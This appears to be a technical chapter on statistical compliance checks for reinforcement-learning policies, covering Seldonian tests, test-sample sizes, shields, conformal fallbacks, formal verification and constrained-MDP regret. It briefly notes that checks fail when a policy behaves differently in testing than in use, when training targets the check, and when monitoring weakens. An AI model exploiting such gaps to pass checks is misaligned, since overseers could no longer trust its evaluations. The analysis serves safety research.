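A compliance check applies a decision rule to evidence about a finished policy's behaviour, usually a set of test episodes, to judge whether the policy meets a requirement such as a limit on average cost. Because the evidence is limited, the rule can pass a policy that breaks the requirement (a *false pass*) or reject one that meets it (a *false rejection*).

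The delivery robot meets its average-cost limit of 1 if it takes the fast route, which costs 4, on at most 25% of deliveries. Suppose a tester observes some deliveries and passes the robot if the number of fast trips is no higher than a pass mark:

| Test deliveries | Pass mark | Robot just over 25% passes | 30% robot passes | 20% robot fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| 100 | 17 | 4% | 0.2% | 73% |
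| 1,000 | 226 | 4% | Almost never | 2% |

With a pass mark of 25 out of 100, which corresponds to an average cost of 1, a robot slightly over the limit would pass more often than not. Lowering the mark to 17 solves this problem, but a robot with a real margin of safety then fails 73% of the time. Reducing both errors at once requires more evidence.

### The Seldonian design

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a general design that controls false passes. They called it *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Their requirement applies to the whole procedure that turns data into a policy:

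$$\mathbb{P}\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm $a$ returns, and $g$ is positive for an unacceptable policy. For a limit on average cost, $g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Z] - d$. The tolerated probability of a false pass is $\delta$, often 0.05. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy, by any method.
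3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on $g$ for the candidate, by a method whose bounds are correct with probability at least $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most 0. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The second part of the data had no influence on the choice of candidate, so it gives an unbiased estimate.

For the bound in step 3, a common choice is Student's t-test. With $m$ test episodes, an average cost $\bar Z$ and a sample standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the upper bound on the expected cost is

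$$U = \bar Z + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.65 for $\delta = 0.05$ and a large sample. If the robot makes 220 fast trips in 1,000 deliveries, its average cost is 0.88 and the bound is 0.97, so it passes.

The t-test assumes that the sample average is roughly normal, which is a poor approximation when most of the cost comes from rare events. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any cost between 0 and a known maximum $b$, and adds a margin of $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the sample average. For the same 1,000 deliveries, this gives a bound of 1.03, so the robot fails the test.

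The person who sets the requirement only needs to recognise bad behaviour when it occurs, for example by marking each episode as acceptable or not. They do not need to know $g$ for any policy in advance. Thomas and colleagues describe this as moving the burden from the user of an algorithm to its designer.

One test of the Seldonian algorithm used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, and a new policy was required not to cause more hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) than the current one. An ordinary learning algorithm often proposed policies that broke this requirement, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the current policy when the evidence was too weak, and it could improve on that policy with three to six months of data.

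The probability $1-\delta$ describes the procedure, not an individual policy that has passed. Suppose a team runs the procedure 1,000 times and 990 of the candidates are bad. With $\delta = 0.05$, up to about 50 bad candidates may pass, along with at most 10 good ones. Most of the policies that pass could be bad even though the guarantee holds. A check works best on candidates that are already likely to comply.

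### A high-confidence test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a Seldonian test to Safe RLHF, which limits a language model's average harm score. The method first trains a candidate under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\sigma}[C] \le \tau .$$

Here $C$ is the score from a learned cost model, $\hat\sigma[C]$ is its standard deviation across answers, and $\tau$ is the limit. The factor $K(\delta)$ shrinks as the training batches and the test set grow. This stricter constraint makes the candidate more likely to pass the test that follows, but the guarantee comes entirely from that test.

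The developer collects the candidate's answers to prompts not used in training, scores them with the cost model, and applies the t-test. If the scores of 4,000 answers had a standard deviation of 5, the margin at 90% confidence would be about 0.1. The candidate would then pass the test for a limit of 0 if its average score was −0.1 or lower. For any other limit, the developer has to subtract the limit from each score first, a step missing from the published algorithm. If the candidate fails, the developer can go back to the original model.

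In the main experiment, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, allowing a 10% chance of a false pass. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from a larger set. All 30 candidates passed, and evaluation on a large separate dataset confirmed that they all met the limit. Even if the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 9.5%. Because every candidate complied, the experiment did not test whether the check would reject a policy that exceeded the limit.

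A second experiment with a Llama model used 72,000 training examples, 4,000 test examples and five limits. Both the new method and Safe RLHF complied at limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method complied at −9 and −12. The experiment had one run at each limit, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This difference comes from the stricter training constraint, since the final test does not change the model. The guarantee applies to the average score from the cost model, so errors in the cost model also affect the guarantee, and very safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

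### How many test episodes a check needs

When the requirement is that violations must be rare, the arithmetic is the same as for showing that a base policy is safe. Solving $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \delta$ for the number of clean episodes $N$, where $\epsilon$ is the highest permitted violation rate, gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)} \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

To show at 95% confidence that a policy commits violations in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes, a tester needs 2,995 episodes without a violation. If the test allows one violation, the number rises to about 4,740.

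Requiring zero violations in 2,995 episodes also rejects many good policies. A policy that breaks the rule once in 10,000 episodes is ten times safer than required, but it has a 26% chance of failing the test. A policy that is twice as safe as required has a 78% chance of failing.

Testing several candidates makes false passes more likely. If twenty independent candidates all have a violation rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and each is tested on its own 2,995 episodes, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each candidate then has to pass at $\delta = 0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which takes 5,989 episodes without a violation, or almost 120,000 for all twenty. The correction is valid even if the candidates share test episodes or resemble each other.

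The Seldonian split avoids most of this extra testing by choosing one candidate before the test, so 2,995 clean episodes are enough. But if that candidate fails and the developer trains another in response, reusing the same test episodes brings back the multiple-testing problem. Training against the check can undermine it entirely.

The arithmetic also holds only if the episodes are independent. Suppose 3,000 test deliveries took place over 30 days and the robot breaks the rule only in fog. Deliveries on the same day share the weather, so the evidence about fog is closer to 30 independent observations than to 3,000.

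### Switching to a fallback action

A rejected policy yields no benefit, even if it violates the constraint in only a few recognisable situations. Some checks therefore repair the policy instead of rejecting it. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that aims to change an existing policy no more than necessary. It keeps the policy's action in most cases and switches to a safer fallback action in the rest.

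A violation here is a loss at or above a cutoff $c$, and its probability may not exceed a budget $\epsilon$. For each case $x$, a fitted model estimates how much the switch would reduce the probability of a violation:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{P}(\text{violation} \mid x, \text{existing action}) - \mathbb{P}(\text{violation} \mid x, \text{fallback action}).$$

The method switches whenever $\Delta(x)$ reaches a threshold. Joshi and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are exactly right, a rule of this form meets the budget with the fewest possible switches.

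Since the probabilities are only estimates, the threshold comes from $n$ separate calibration cases with known outcomes. The method picks the highest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{number of violations} + 1}{n+1} \le \epsilon .$$

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is a violation. With 999 calibration cases and a budget of 2%, at most 19 may be violations. A budget of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 calibration cases, and with exactly 999, none may be a violation.

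This is a *conformal* method. It calibrates a threshold on past cases and assumes only that the next case is exchangeable with them, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Under this assumption, the violation probability stays within the budget if the fallback action never causes a violation. If the fallback can fail too, the violation probability may exceed the budget by an amount that shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$, under further conditions on how well the model predicts the benefit of switching. Both guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets. They are weaker than a Seldonian guarantee because the method does not control the probability that the particular threshold in use exceeds the budget.

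Joshi and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible responses. Ordering additional tests never caused a loss above 6, so it was a safe fallback when the cutoff was 7. The existing policy caused violations in 4% of cases. With a 2% limit on violations, the method ordered additional tests in 6% of cases and reduced violations to 2%. The average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63, whereas ordering tests for everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

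At a cutoff of 4, no response was completely safe, but the method reduced violations from 18% to the permitted 10% by switching in 9% of cases. With random switching, the same reduction required switching in 22% of cases. The model is therefore useful because it identifies the cases in which switching helps most.

Joshi and colleagues also sent hard exam questions from a small language model to a larger one that reasons at length. The larger model was wrong 23.4% of the time, so no threshold could have met an error budget of, say, 10%. With a budget of 30%, the method sent 48% of questions to the larger model, compared with 63% under random switching, and used 19% less computation.

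The theory treats each case as a decision that has no effect on the next. A robot that switches routes ends up somewhere else, so calibration cases from the original policy no longer represent the choices it will face.

### Shields that block single actions

A *shield* checks each action before the policy carries it out, and blocks or replaces the action if it could lead to too much danger later. Most shields also operate during training.

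Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. For each state $s$, their method first computes $\beta(s)$, an upper bound on the danger that remains even if the agent behaves as safely as possible from there. It then gives the agent a risk allowance $q$, which starts at the total limit. When the agent takes an action, it must divide this allowance among the possible next states:

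$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q, \qquad \alpha(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

The allowance for the next state $s'$ is $\alpha(s')$. (A policy that randomises has to satisfy the first condition only on average over its actions.)

Suppose the delivery robot has a risk allowance of 5%. One turning always leads to a narrow street where even the safest driving has an 8% risk, so the shield blocks it. Another leads to the narrow street half the time and to an open road otherwise. The shield permits this one because the robot can assign 8% to the narrow street and 2% to the open road, which averages 5%. If the robot reaches the open road, it may take a risk of up to 2% there.

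Every policy that follows these rules stays within the total limit, both in training and in use, and the best policy under the shield is close to the best permitted policy overall. However, the designer must know the transition probabilities that affect safety, and the computed values of $\beta$ must never be below the true values. The usual algorithm approaches the true values from below, so stopping it early would understate the danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use variants that approach from above.

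Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, use a simpler rule. Alongside the main policy, they train a *backup policy* to be as safe as possible. At step $t$, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk is at least the step's budget $\epsilon_t$, the backup policy acts instead. The budgets must sum to at most the total permitted risk $\epsilon$. With a total of 5% and 100 steps, each step's budget could be 0.05%.

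The theorem states that the total risk stays within $\epsilon$ as long as the backup policy's own risk from the start is below $\epsilon$. This is too strong, because the backup policy's risk and the step budgets can add up to more than $\epsilon$. Suppose the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 4.5%, and the main policy then uses almost its full budget of 0.05% at each of the other 99 steps. All the conditions hold, but the total risk is about 9%. A designer can restore the guarantee by keeping the sum of the backup policy's initial risk and all the step budgets within $\epsilon$.

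Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two shields in small environments with known transition probabilities. In a grid world with coloured bombs, RECREG scored 26.3 and the earlier shield 19.0, and both were within the margin of error of the required 99% safety. In a media-streaming task, RECREG scored −21.4 and the earlier shield −26.0, but RECREG's measured safety was 95.1%, below the required 96%, while the earlier shield's was 99.0%. The earlier shield can in theory represent better policies, but it is harder to learn with because the policy must also decide how to divide the allowance each time it chooses an action.

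RECREG can also enforce rules about the order of events by adding a small memory to the state. In a submarine video game, for example, a rule that the player must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver needed 31 memory states.

If nobody knows the transition probabilities, RECREG can estimate them from experience, but the guarantee then requires a number of visits to every state and action that grows in proportion to

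$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S|\,\log\frac{|A||S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps to look ahead, $\epsilon'$ is smaller than the risk allowed at a step, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 10 steps, a risk of 0.1% and 100 states, the part before the logarithm is already 10 billion. The program also has to make these visits before the shield becomes reliable. Versions for neural networks therefore rely on learned models, and their safety depends on how accurate those models are.

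### Certifying controllers in a simulator

A factory that trains many controllers may want to know whether each one is acceptable without running thousands of tests every time. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) predicts this from fewer simulations. It scores a controller in each operating condition on its violations, its CVaR over the worst 5% of cases and its recovery time, and counts a score below 0.8 as a failure. A controller is acceptable if it fails in at most 5% of the conditions in a *deployment contract*, which describes the expected mixture of normal and stressful conditions.

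The procedure concentrates its simulations on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, especially those that are likely in use. A neural network then predicts the controller's failure rate, $\hat p$. Finally, a conformal step compares the network's predictions with measured results for 500 other controllers and computes a safety margin $q$. The decision is

- *deploy* if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$;
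- *do not deploy* if $\hat p > 0.05$;
- *abstain* in all other cases, and use a conventional controller.

In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers that the method deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases, and the alternative did so in 79.8%. Without the option to abstain, the method's unsafe share rose to 16.4%. The search used about 152 simulations per controller, while methods that did not focus on the boundary used 280 to 320.

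The theorem limits the probability that a controller is both unsafe and deployed to 10%, counting all controllers, which is a different measure from the 4.4%. If the method deployed only 20% of controllers, half of the deployed ones could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the new controller comes from the same process as the 500 calibration controllers, which isn't true if an engineer submits only the best of many attempts.

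The margin can also be too large, because the formula compares the predicted failure rate with a label that is 1 for an unacceptable controller and 0 for an acceptable one. A controller that fails in 6% of conditions is unacceptable, so a perfectly accurate prediction of 0.06 counts as an error of 0.94. If more than a tenth of the calibration controllers were like this, $q$ would be at least 0.94 and the rule would never deploy any controller. The method works only if unacceptable controllers are rare in the calibration set, or if the network gives most of them predictions close to 1, whatever their actual failure rates.

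### Formal verification

Test episodes can miss a rare failure. Formal verification uses the network's weights to try to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts the methods mainly by whether they examine single decisions or whole episodes, and by whether they give proofs or probabilities.

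A robot with an obstacle straight ahead should never choose to drive forward, even if its sensors make small errors. Its network scores the actions "forward", "left" and "right", and the robot takes the one with the highest score. One way to prove that it never chooses "forward" is to turn the network and this property into logical constraints, then search for a counterexample, meaning a sensor reading that makes the robot drive forward. If the search is exhaustive and finds none, the property holds.

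Another approach calculates ranges for the scores. If "forward" scores between 0.2 and 0.5 and "left" scores between 0.6 and 0.9, the property holds for the whole region. If the range for "forward" is 0.2 to 0.7, the ranges overlap and the result is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges may be wider than the true ones. The verifier then splits the region into smaller parts and repeats the calculation on each, which can require exponentially many splits.

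| Question | What the answer guarantees | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can any input in this region cause an unsafe action? | A proof for every such input, or a counterexample | NP-hard; covers only one decision |
| How likely is an unsafe action in this region? | A bound that holds with high probability | Some chance of error |
| Which inputs cause unsafe actions? | A map of the dangerous region | Exact maps are usually too slow to compute |
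| Can any episode reach an unsafe state? | Safety over whole episodes | Needs a model of the environment |

A proof about single decisions doesn't guarantee that a whole episode is safe. Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can add up over many steps even if the policy is robust at each one. A proof about a whole episode must cover every state that the policy and environment could reach together, and the calculated ranges of those states tend to widen with each step. Exact proofs soon become impractical for high-dimensional states or long episodes.

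Accepting a small error can save much time. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact map of the unsafe inputs took 6,352 seconds to compute. A method that relies partly on sampling covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Missing almost a tenth of the region is a serious gap if the aim is to certify safety, but a partial map can still show developers where to retrain the policy or add a shield.

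The comparison covers small networks on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. Existing methods work poorly on Transformers, the networks behind current language models, because many verifiers work best on piecewise-linear functions and attention is not piecewise linear. Policies that remember earlier inputs are also difficult to verify, because a verifier may include memory states that no real episode could produce and report a violation that could not occur.

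### When tests differ from use

Any check that relies on test episodes is reliable only if those episodes resemble the ones in use. Suppose one delivery in 100 involves a street market, but none of the test deliveries do. The robot could break the rule at every market and still complete 2,995 test deliveries without a violation, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Its violation rate in use would be about 1 in 100, ten times the limit.

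The assumption can fail because the world changes or because people react to the policy. The paper on high-confidence RLHF assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and acknowledges that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. A new policy can also create the difference, because its actions lead to states that the old policy rarely visited and about which the old policy's data contain little evidence.

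Jang and colleagues measured how much their guarantee weakens when operating conditions differ from the contract. When 10% of the conditions differed, the share of deployed controllers that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. When 30% differed, it reached 19.4%, though regular recalibration on new data reduced this to 9.2%. The guarantee also applies only to the simulator, so they recommend running a new controller in parallel with the real process before giving it control.

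A certificate can allow for some differences in advance. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) assume that the policy receives a distorted version of the true state, and that the total distortion over an episode stays within a fixed bound. They add random noise to the policy's input, which limits how much a small distortion can change its behaviour. They use an entropic risk measure to calculate the lowest risk-adjusted reward that any permitted distortion could produce.

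Policies trained to avoid risk generally had better certified results than ordinary ones, especially under large distortions, but too much caution in training made the results worse again. The certificate covers errors in what the policy observes, such as those caused by a dirty camera, but not changes in how the environment responds to actions, such as those caused by an icy road.

A compliance check also assumes that the policy behaves the same way in testing as in use. This is harder to confirm if developers cannot easily follow what a system is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

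## What enforcement costs: the kinds of regret

A strict compliance check gives a developer a reason to train a more cautious policy than the limit requires, which lowers reward. This loss is easy to confuse with two others. One is the loss from the constraint itself, which is the reward of the best unrestricted policy minus that of the best permitted policy. The other is *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with using the best permitted policy in every episode.

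For the delivery robot, the best unrestricted policy earns 10 per delivery and the best permitted one earns 7, so the constraint reduces the best possible earnings by 3. Suppose the robot currently earns 6.5, and the developer lowered the training target for average cost from 1 to 0.8 to pass a check. Of the 3.5 shortfall from the unrestricted policy, the constraint accounts for 3, the lower target for 0.2, and learning error for the remaining 0.3. The learning error adds to the regret with every delivery until training corrects it.

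More experience reduces regret, and more test episodes reduce the loss from the check. Neither affects the reward given up to meet the requirement, which depends only on the requirement itself. This loss rises to 4 if the robot may not randomise, and is 3.95 if the limit applies to the worst 5% of deliveries instead of the average. Regret is measured against the best permitted policy, so an algorithm with very low regret can still earn far less reward than an unrestricted one.

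### Weak and strong regret

Let $V^*$ be the expected reward of the best permitted policy, and let $V_k$ and $C_k$ be the expected reward and cost of the policy in episode $k$. The simplest way to score $K$ episodes of learning under a limit $d$ is to add up the differences:

$$\text{weak regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(V^* - V_k), \qquad \text{weak violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(C_k - d).$$

In these sums, a very safe episode can cancel an unsafe one. The strong versions count only the shortfalls and the excesses, with $[x]_+ = \max(x, 0)$:

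$$\text{strong regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}[V^* - V_k]_+, \qquad \text{strong violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}[C_k - d]_+.$$

Suppose the robot's policy is "always fast" in one episode out of four and "always slow" in the other three, with one delivery per episode. A fast episode earns 3 more than the best permitted policy and exceeds the limit by 3. A slow episode earns 1 less and is 1 under the limit. Over 1,000 episodes the totals are:

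| | 250 fast episodes | 750 slow episodes | Weak total | Strong total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | −750 | +750 | 0 | 750 |
| Violation | +750 | −750 | 0 | 750 |

This counts as perfect learning under the weak measures. Primal-dual training behaves this way when its multiplier keeps overshooting, as it did in the earlier example with a step size of 0.1.

Whether the strong total reflects a real harm depends on the requirement. A robot that chooses the fast route at random with probability 1/4 on every delivery also makes about 250 fast trips, but its strong regret and violation are both zero because the policy complies in every episode. Pedestrians are no safer with the second robot. If the requirement limits only the long-run average, the weak measure is adequate for a regular cycle like this one. It is inadequate when the unsafe episodes come in one long stretch, or when later caution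 cannot make up for the harm. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that hits a wall and then drives too carefully in the next episode.

A bound on strong violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total violation is at most $B$, then at most $B/\epsilon$ episodes can exceed the limit by $\epsilon$ or more. A bound on weak violation guarantees only that a policy drawn at random from the whole history has an acceptable cost on average over the draw, so it doesn't limit the number of bad episodes in this way.

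### Damping the swings

Most primal-dual algorithms had guarantees only for the weak measures, and Müller and colleagues trace this to the swings themselves rather than to loose proofs. They remove the swings by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[Z]-d\big) + \tau\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the *entropy* of the policy, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly, and $\tau$ sets the strength of both terms. The policy maximises this expression while the multiplier minimises it. The entropy term makes the policy change gradually as $\lambda$ moves, and the other term pulls $\lambda$ back towards zero.

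For the robot, the best response to a given $\lambda$ is now to take the fast route with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4(1-\lambda)/\tau}},$$

a smooth curve in place of a jump at $\lambda = 1$. The two sides can therefore settle. With $\tau = 0.1$ they do so at $\lambda \approx 1.02$ and $p \approx 0.276$, which gives an average cost of 1.10. The added terms have stopped the swings but moved the solution slightly over the limit. With $\tau = 0.01$ the cost is 1.01, but the curve is steeper, so training needs smaller steps to remain stable.

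In an unknown environment, each episode of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past visits, and adjust the estimates in favour of actions that it has rarely tried.
2. Evaluate the current policy in this estimated model.
3. Shift the policy's probabilities towards actions with higher values, and update the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow (1-\eta\tau)\lambda + \eta(\hat C - d)$, keeping it between 0 and a cap.
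4. Run the policy that it has just evaluated for one episode and record the results.

Müller and colleagues prove that strong regret and strong violation both grow at most in proportion to $K^{13/14}$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. This was the first such result for an efficient primal-dual algorithm. It means the algorithm cannot keep violating the limit at a constant rate, but halving the bound on the average violation per episode takes $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ times as many episodes, compared with four times as many for a bound of order $\sqrt K$.

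Their simulations used small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary primal-dual method kept violating the constraint throughout. Changing its learning rate altered the frequency of its oscillations but not their size, whereas the regularised version settled down. The ordinary method still had lower weak regret. The researchers tuned the settings by hand because, with the theorem's values, the benefit of regularisation would have taken many episodes to appear.

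Swings in the penalty weight increase both regret and constraint violation. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compares methods on quadrotor and building-control benchmarks. The comparison method's penalty weight varied about three times as widely as the proposed method's, and its policy crossed the budget about four times as often on the quadrotor and nine times as often in the building. Regret grew when the weight was too high and the policy was too cautious, while violation grew when the weight was too low.

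### Buying low violation with regret

A learner can offset its errors by aiming below the limit. For the robot with $\tau = 0.1$, lowering the limit by 0.11 would bring the average cost back under 1. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm called FlexDOME, which combines the two damping terms with a safety margin $\epsilon_k$ that starts large and shrinks as the estimates improve.

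Once the margin is small enough for some policy to meet the tightened limit, their analysis bounds each episode by

$$[V^*-V_k]_+ \le e_k + \frac{H}{\zeta}\,\epsilon_k, \qquad [C_k-d]_+ \le [\,e'_k - \epsilon_k\,]_+,$$

where $e_k$ and $e'_k$ collect the errors from learning and damping, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\zeta$ measures how far below the limit some policy can keep its cost. The margin raises the bound on lost reward but lowers the bound on violation. When the margin is larger than the error $e'_k$, the violation is exactly zero.

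The learning error shrinks roughly as $k^{-1/6}$, so the margin cannot shrink any faster. Summing $k^{-1/6}$ over $K$ episodes gives about $1.2\,K^{5/6}$. Strong regret is therefore of order $K^{5/6}$, while strong violation grows only with powers of $\log K$. If the robot's margin were exactly $k^{-1/6}$, it would still be 0.1 after a million deliveries, and the total reward lost to the margin would be about 120,000, compared with 1,000 for a regret of exactly $\sqrt K$.

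The near-constant total includes an initial phase in which the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode. The length of this phase grows at least as fast as $H^9$, so the constant can be very large. In experiments with 20 states, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. FlexDOME then kept violation close to zero while two other methods oscillated, but in the standard setting with a fixed limit it had slightly more regret than the better of the two. These results support using a shrinking margin but do not test the theorem's schedule.

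Other algorithms already achieve $\sqrt K$ for both strong regret and strong violation, but their guarantees do not cover the final policy, which is the one a developer would normally keep. Under a strong bound, most episodes are nearly safe, but the last one may be an exception.

### Optimism, pessimism and slack

Learners deal with uncertainty through *optimism* or *pessimism*. An optimistic learner assumes that an untested action is as good as the data allow, so it tries the action to find out. A pessimistic learner assumes the worst that the data allow. Suppose the robot has taken a new route 100 times at an average cost of 0.8, and that any single trip costs between 0 and 4. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is between 0.31 and 1.29, with 95% confidence in each bound separately. Under a limit of 1, an optimist would use the route freely, but a pessimist would not, because the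 true average could exceed the limit.

Learning algorithms usually need to be optimistic about rewards, or they may never find the best policy. Optimism about costs leads to violations, while pessimism leads to lost reward. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study a setting where the learner has to estimate even the limit from samples. Their algorithm works with either an optimistic or a pessimistic estimate of the limit, and has weak regret and weak violation of order $\sqrt K$. Stricter estimates reduce violation and raise regret. In experiments with an algorithm that starts from a safe policy, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) found that more pessimism made constraint satisfaction more robust. Regret was lowest at an intermediate level of optimism, because too little left the agent stuck near its starting behaviour and too much made it explore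 for too long.

Learning with no violations at all requires some prior knowledge, because a learner that knows nothing about costs cannot tell that an action is unsafe without trying it. The usual assumption is a known safe policy with some *slack*, the amount by which its expected cost is below the limit. The learner can then mix a little exploration into safe behaviour. If the new policy's cost could be as high as $w$, which is above the limit $d$, and the safe policy has slack $m$, the learner can try the new policy with probability

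$$\frac{m}{w-d+m}$$

and keep the expected cost of the mixture within the limit. For the robot, a new route could cost up to 4. With a safe route that has a slack of 1, the robot can try the new route on a quarter of deliveries. With a slack of 0.1, it can do so on only about 3%, and learning is much slower.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, reduce this dependence on the initial slack. Their algorithm first uses the known safe policy to search for another policy with more slack. It compares an optimistic estimate of the largest possible slack, $\zeta$, with a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's slack, and stops when the second is at least half the first. The new policy then serves as the safe component for the rest of learning. Leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem, the regret falls from

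$$\frac{\sqrt K}{m} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta} + \frac{1}{m\zeta}.$$

With a million episodes, $m = 0.001$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, the first expression is 1,000,000, or one unit per episode, and the second is 20,000.

They also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can do better in general. This is partly because a profitable action may have a cost exactly at the limit or above it by order $1/\sqrt K$, and a learner cannot reliably tell these cases apart in $K$ episodes. It has to hold back enough to be safe in the second case, so it also loses reward in the first.

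The result covers *adversarial* rewards, which may change arbitrarily between episodes, while costs keep a fixed distribution. Regret compares the learner with the best single permitted policy in hindsight, and it uses the weak sum because a learner can beat a fixed policy in some episodes without breaking the constraints. If rewards are fixed and every policy the learner uses complies, none can beat the best permitted policy, so weak and strong regret are the same.

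Before each episode, the algorithm randomly picks either the safe policy or the exploratory one, so "zero violation" here means only that the limit holds on average over that choice.

### Bounds in different settings

The table uses $K$, $S$ and $A$ for the numbers of episodes, states and actions. It omits constants and logarithms, and includes the size of the problem only in the first two rows. "Slack exists" means that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit.

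| Setting | Bound | Main assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility: small final violation allowed | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes | Known rewards and costs | Liu, Li and Yang |
| Strict feasibility: no final violation | $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes | Known rewards, costs and size of slack | Liu, Li and Yang |
| No cancellation between episodes | Strong regret and violation $K^{13/14}$ | Slack exists, and its size is known | Müller and colleagues |
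| The same, with a shrinking margin | Strong regret $K^{5/6}$, strong violation nearly constant | Slack exists, and its size is known | Zuo, Wang and He |
| Adversarial rewards, no violation | Weak regret $\sqrt K/\zeta + 1/(m\zeta)$ | Known safe policy with slack $m$ | Zuo and Stradi |
| Limit at every step | Weak regret $\sqrt K$, violation $\sqrt K$ without cancellation | Some safe policy exists | Zuo, Stradi and colleagues |
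| One unbroken run of $T$ steps | Weak regret and violation $\sqrt T$ | Slack exists, and its size is known | Yu and colleagues |
| Entropic risk constraint | Weak regret and violation $K^{3/4}$ | An optimal policy needs only the state and a running budget | Ghosh and Moharrami |

The first two rows come from Liu, Li and Yang (2026), *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*. They count the episodes needed to find a policy whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best permitted one. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's cost may also exceed the limit by up to $\epsilon$. The formula for this case gives 10 million episodes with 10 states, 10 actions, $H = 10$ steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the same order as for a problem with no constraint. Requiring exact compliance multiplies this by $H^2/\zeta^2$, which is 100 when the slack $\zeta$ is 1 and 10,000 when it is 0.1. Both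 results apply to the final policy, which is a random mixture of all the policies used in training, and both allow violations during training.

Limits at every step are stricter than a limit on an episode's total. If two steps have costs of 2 and 0, their total complies with a limit of 2, but the first step breaks a limit of 1 per step. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, call an action safe if its own average cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to has a safe action. Their algorithm keeps every action that the data have not yet ruled out, so it violates the limit while learning.

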